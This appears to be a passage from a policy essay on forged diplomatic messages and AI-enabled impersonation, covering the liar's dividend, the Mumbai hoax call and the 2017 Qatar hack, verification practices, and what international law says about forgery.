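The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the advantage liars gain once everyone knows that recordings can be faked, since they can more easily deny real ones. In March 2024, Russian state media published a recording of German air force officers discussing Taurus cruise missiles on a video call, and Berlin confirmed that it was genuine. A less honest government could now call such a recording a deepfake, and few outsiders could prove otherwise.

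In *The Liar's Dividend*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno tested this kind of denial in experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Politicians who falsely dismissed a scandal as misinformation won back some support among people who had read about it, but little among people who had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing fake video was common, so a video may be easier to deny today.

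Moscow benefited in the opposite way, by standing by a false record. It could do so because a denial is weak evidence that a record is fake. Suppose a neutral diplomat thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the transcript is real. London and Paris will certainly deny it if it is fake, but they will very probably deny it if it is real too, say nine times out of ten. Their denial should therefore lower the diplomat's estimate only to about 18 percent. The mistakes in the text are much stronger evidence. If such mistakes appear in 2 percent of genuine leaks and 30 percent of forgeries, noticing them should cut the estimate from 20 percent to below 2 percent.

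A government that doesn't want to know the truth may defend a document even when it knows the document is forged. Doing so is worthwhile if the benefit exceeds the expected loss, which is the chance that the audience it cares about learns the truth multiplied by what the government would lose if that happened. Better authentication can raise the chance of exposure, but if the benefit is greater than the loss from exposure, the government gains by defending the forgery even when exposure is certain. The Russian government loses little at home from exposure because the state controls most of the news. Its potential loss abroad fell when American envoys treated a forgery as a matter for discussion.

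A digital signature would not have helped London and Paris either. It lets anyone check that a statement came from the holder of a secret key, which works well for a press release. But a genuine leak of a private call would not be signed, so the missing signature did not show whether the transcript was real, and no tool can certify that a conversation did not happen.

Authentication is still useful for undecided audiences. An ally who can quickly establish that a document is false has less excuse for treating it as real, and if enough governments publicly call it false, c rises. Britain and France took almost two days after the first Telegram posts to issue a joint statement, although each had already dismissed the transcript.

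### Forged messages in a crisis

In November 2008, while gunmen were still attacking Mumbai, Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, took a call from a man who said he was Pranab Mukherjee, India's foreign minister, and threatened war. According to the Pakistani newspaper *Dawn*, Pakistan put its air force on high alert for nearly 24 hours. Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, eventually asked Mukherjee about the call, and he said he had not made it. The impostor was able to do this without software because Zardari's staff were willing to put his call through.

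In December 2016, Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Asif, read an invented news story in which an Israeli minister threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and he reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too. Israel's defence ministry replied that nobody had made such a threat. The denial ended the matter because Asif had apparently believed the story and had no use for it once he knew it was false.

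In May 2017 hackers put false quotations from Qatar's emir on the website of its state news agency. Qatar quickly said the site had been hacked, but Saudi and Emirati media kept broadcasting the remarks. Less than two weeks later, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates, Bahrain and Egypt cut off relations and imposed a blockade that lasted until January 2021. Those governments had complained about Qatar for years, so the forged quotations probably affected when they acted more than whether they did. *The Washington Post* later reported that American intelligence officials believed the Emirates had arranged the hack, which the Emirates denied.

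The December transcript looks more like the Qatari case. Edward Lucas, the founder of the Baltic International Security Center, told Cole that he thinks the Russians are preparing for an escalation, which they would justify by claiming that Kaliningrad is under blockade. A month earlier, his centre had reported that the territory could not soon serve as a base for an attack, but that its weakness might give the Kremlin a useful pretext. Better detection would not stop that kind of escalation.

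AI makes governments more likely to mistake a fake message for a real one. An impostor can now imitate many more leaders, and a forger can produce audio to accompany a transcript. An American special operations commander warned in August 2026 that AI-enabled deception raises the chances of a large conflict (Patrick Tucker, *AI-enabled deception threatens future operations, raises chances of large conflict*, 2026). The danger is greatest when a fake message fits what the receiver already fears and leaves little time to check it.

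### New habits and their price

In 2025, the FBI advised people who receive a message from someone claiming to be an American official to find that official's number independently and call it before responding. Foreign ministries can make the same check through a duty officer or an embassy. The account thefts that the FBI and CISA reported in March 2026 are a good reason not to check in the app where the message arrived.

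Some governments want their staff to use official apps. In July 2025 the French prime minister's office instructed ministers and civil servants to use Tchap, a messaging service run by the French state, from September. Only people with an approved official email address and outsiders they invite can open an account, so a stranger cannot simply register as the foreign minister. A previous prime minister had told ministers in 2023 to replace WhatsApp and Signal with a French app called Olvid, and the need for a second instruction suggests habits had not changed much.

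A French minister also cannot use a national app to check whether a message from Berlin is genuine unless the two governments connect their systems. The German armed forces use a messenger built on the same open standard as Tchap, so engineers could probably connect the two. Agreeing on whose list of officials to trust would be harder. Allies might share a list, but France and Russia almost certainly would not, and a forged message would do the most damage between adversaries.

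Leaders may also make fewer informal calls and hold more meetings in person, as Mulligan expects spies to do. There is little evidence of this so far. Ukraine's negotiators joined the meeting on 4 December by video, although their country's future was on the agenda. Meeting in person is expensive and favours large states with embassies everywhere. A small country's foreign minister may have no representative in a distant capital and rely instead on a list of mobile numbers.

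Checking whether an urgent message is real takes time, and the delay can do harm. Suppose a share f of urgent messages are fake, acting on a fake does harm H, and the delay does harm D. Checking is worthwhile when fH is greater than D. On an ordinary day a ten-minute delay does almost no harm, so officials should check every unusual request. In a crisis, if one urgent call in 200 is fake, checking is worthwhile only when acting on the fake would do more than 200 times as much harm as the delay. A threat that could start a war may well meet that condition, but a warning that a missile has gone off course is less likely to. The best solution is to reduce D before a crisis begins, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963 by agreeing on a line that needs no further check.

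Back channels would suffer most. Governments use them to float offers they can later disown, and officials can explore compromises more freely when no one is taking notes. Signal suits this well because its encryption lets the receiver know who sent a message without being able to prove it to anyone else. If governments insisted on signed messages to guard against AI impersonation, the other side could publish proof of who made each offer. Governments would then be certain who was speaking but would have less reason to speak informally.

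### What law and custom say

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations of 1961 requires host states to permit and protect an embassy's free communication for official purposes, including messages in code. Official correspondence is inviolable, and nobody may open or detain the diplomatic bag. But the convention has no rule against forging a message in another government's name. Because it concerns embassies, it also largely does not cover calls between leaders' mobile phones.

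States have intercepted each other's diplomatic messages for centuries, even when doing so broke rules they had accepted, and no general treaty forbids spying in peacetime. A government that catches a foreign spy prosecutes the spy, or expels one who has diplomatic immunity, and continues its own spying. Governments tolerate the practice because they all benefit from it. Impersonation is harder to excuse this way because it adds false statements to exchanges that every government relies on. However, lawyers usually call interference an unlawful intervention only if it was coercive, and a lie alone may not be coercive.

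The one treaty that addressed this kind of falsehood was an older convention on broadcasting, signed in Geneva in 1936. Governments promised to stop broadcasts likely to harm international understanding through statements that the broadcaster knew, or should have known, were incorrect. Nazi Germany, Italy and Japan never joined. The Soviet Union ratified it with reservations in 1983, while France and Britain, the two countries in the forged transcript, withdrew in 1984 and 1985.

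A narrower rule would forbid states to impersonate each other's leaders. As a step towards restraint, the Brookings Institution report *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman and colleagues, 2023) proposed that officials from across a government weigh the benefits and dangers before any agency uses a deepfake. The strongest reason for a rule is that governments need others to believe them, and a service that clones a foreign president's voice weakens trust in its own president's calls. Intelligence services would lose little, since they would keep their other methods.

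Governments have sometimes given up a deception because it was harming something they valued. In the hunt for Osama bin Laden, the CIA used a vaccination campaign in Pakistan as cover. Militants were already attacking health workers there, and news of the ruse added to suspicion of vaccines. In 2014 the White House told American public health schools that the agency would no longer make operational use of vaccination programmes. The United States made this promise unilaterally, and it applied to only one kind of cover.

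A rule about leaders would be harder to keep. Investigators may never publicly identify an impostor, as the Rubio impersonation shows, and a state can hire contractors, as Russia's presidential administration reportedly did for the transcript. The law allows many deceptions in wartime, including false messages to the enemy, and governments would resist giving those up. The rule would also be hard to draft. A ban on impersonating leaders in live calls would not have covered the transcript, because nobody posed as Macron. A ban on all invented quotations would cover satire and ordinary propaganda, and few governments would sign it.

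In the earlier formula, a rule could raise c, the harm to a state from being exposed, but would do little to change q, the chance of exposure. It would work best on states that care about their reputation with the governments likely to complain, and those states are already the least likely to forge a rival's words.

Two governments could instead agree on which messages they will believe. They might decide, for example, that neither will treat a threat of force as official unless it comes over their hotline. Each side could keep that agreement without trusting the other, by ignoring threats that arrive any other way. Such an agreement would have protected Zardari from the person who impersonated Mukherjee, but it would not have stopped the Russian foreign ministry, which acted without being deceived.
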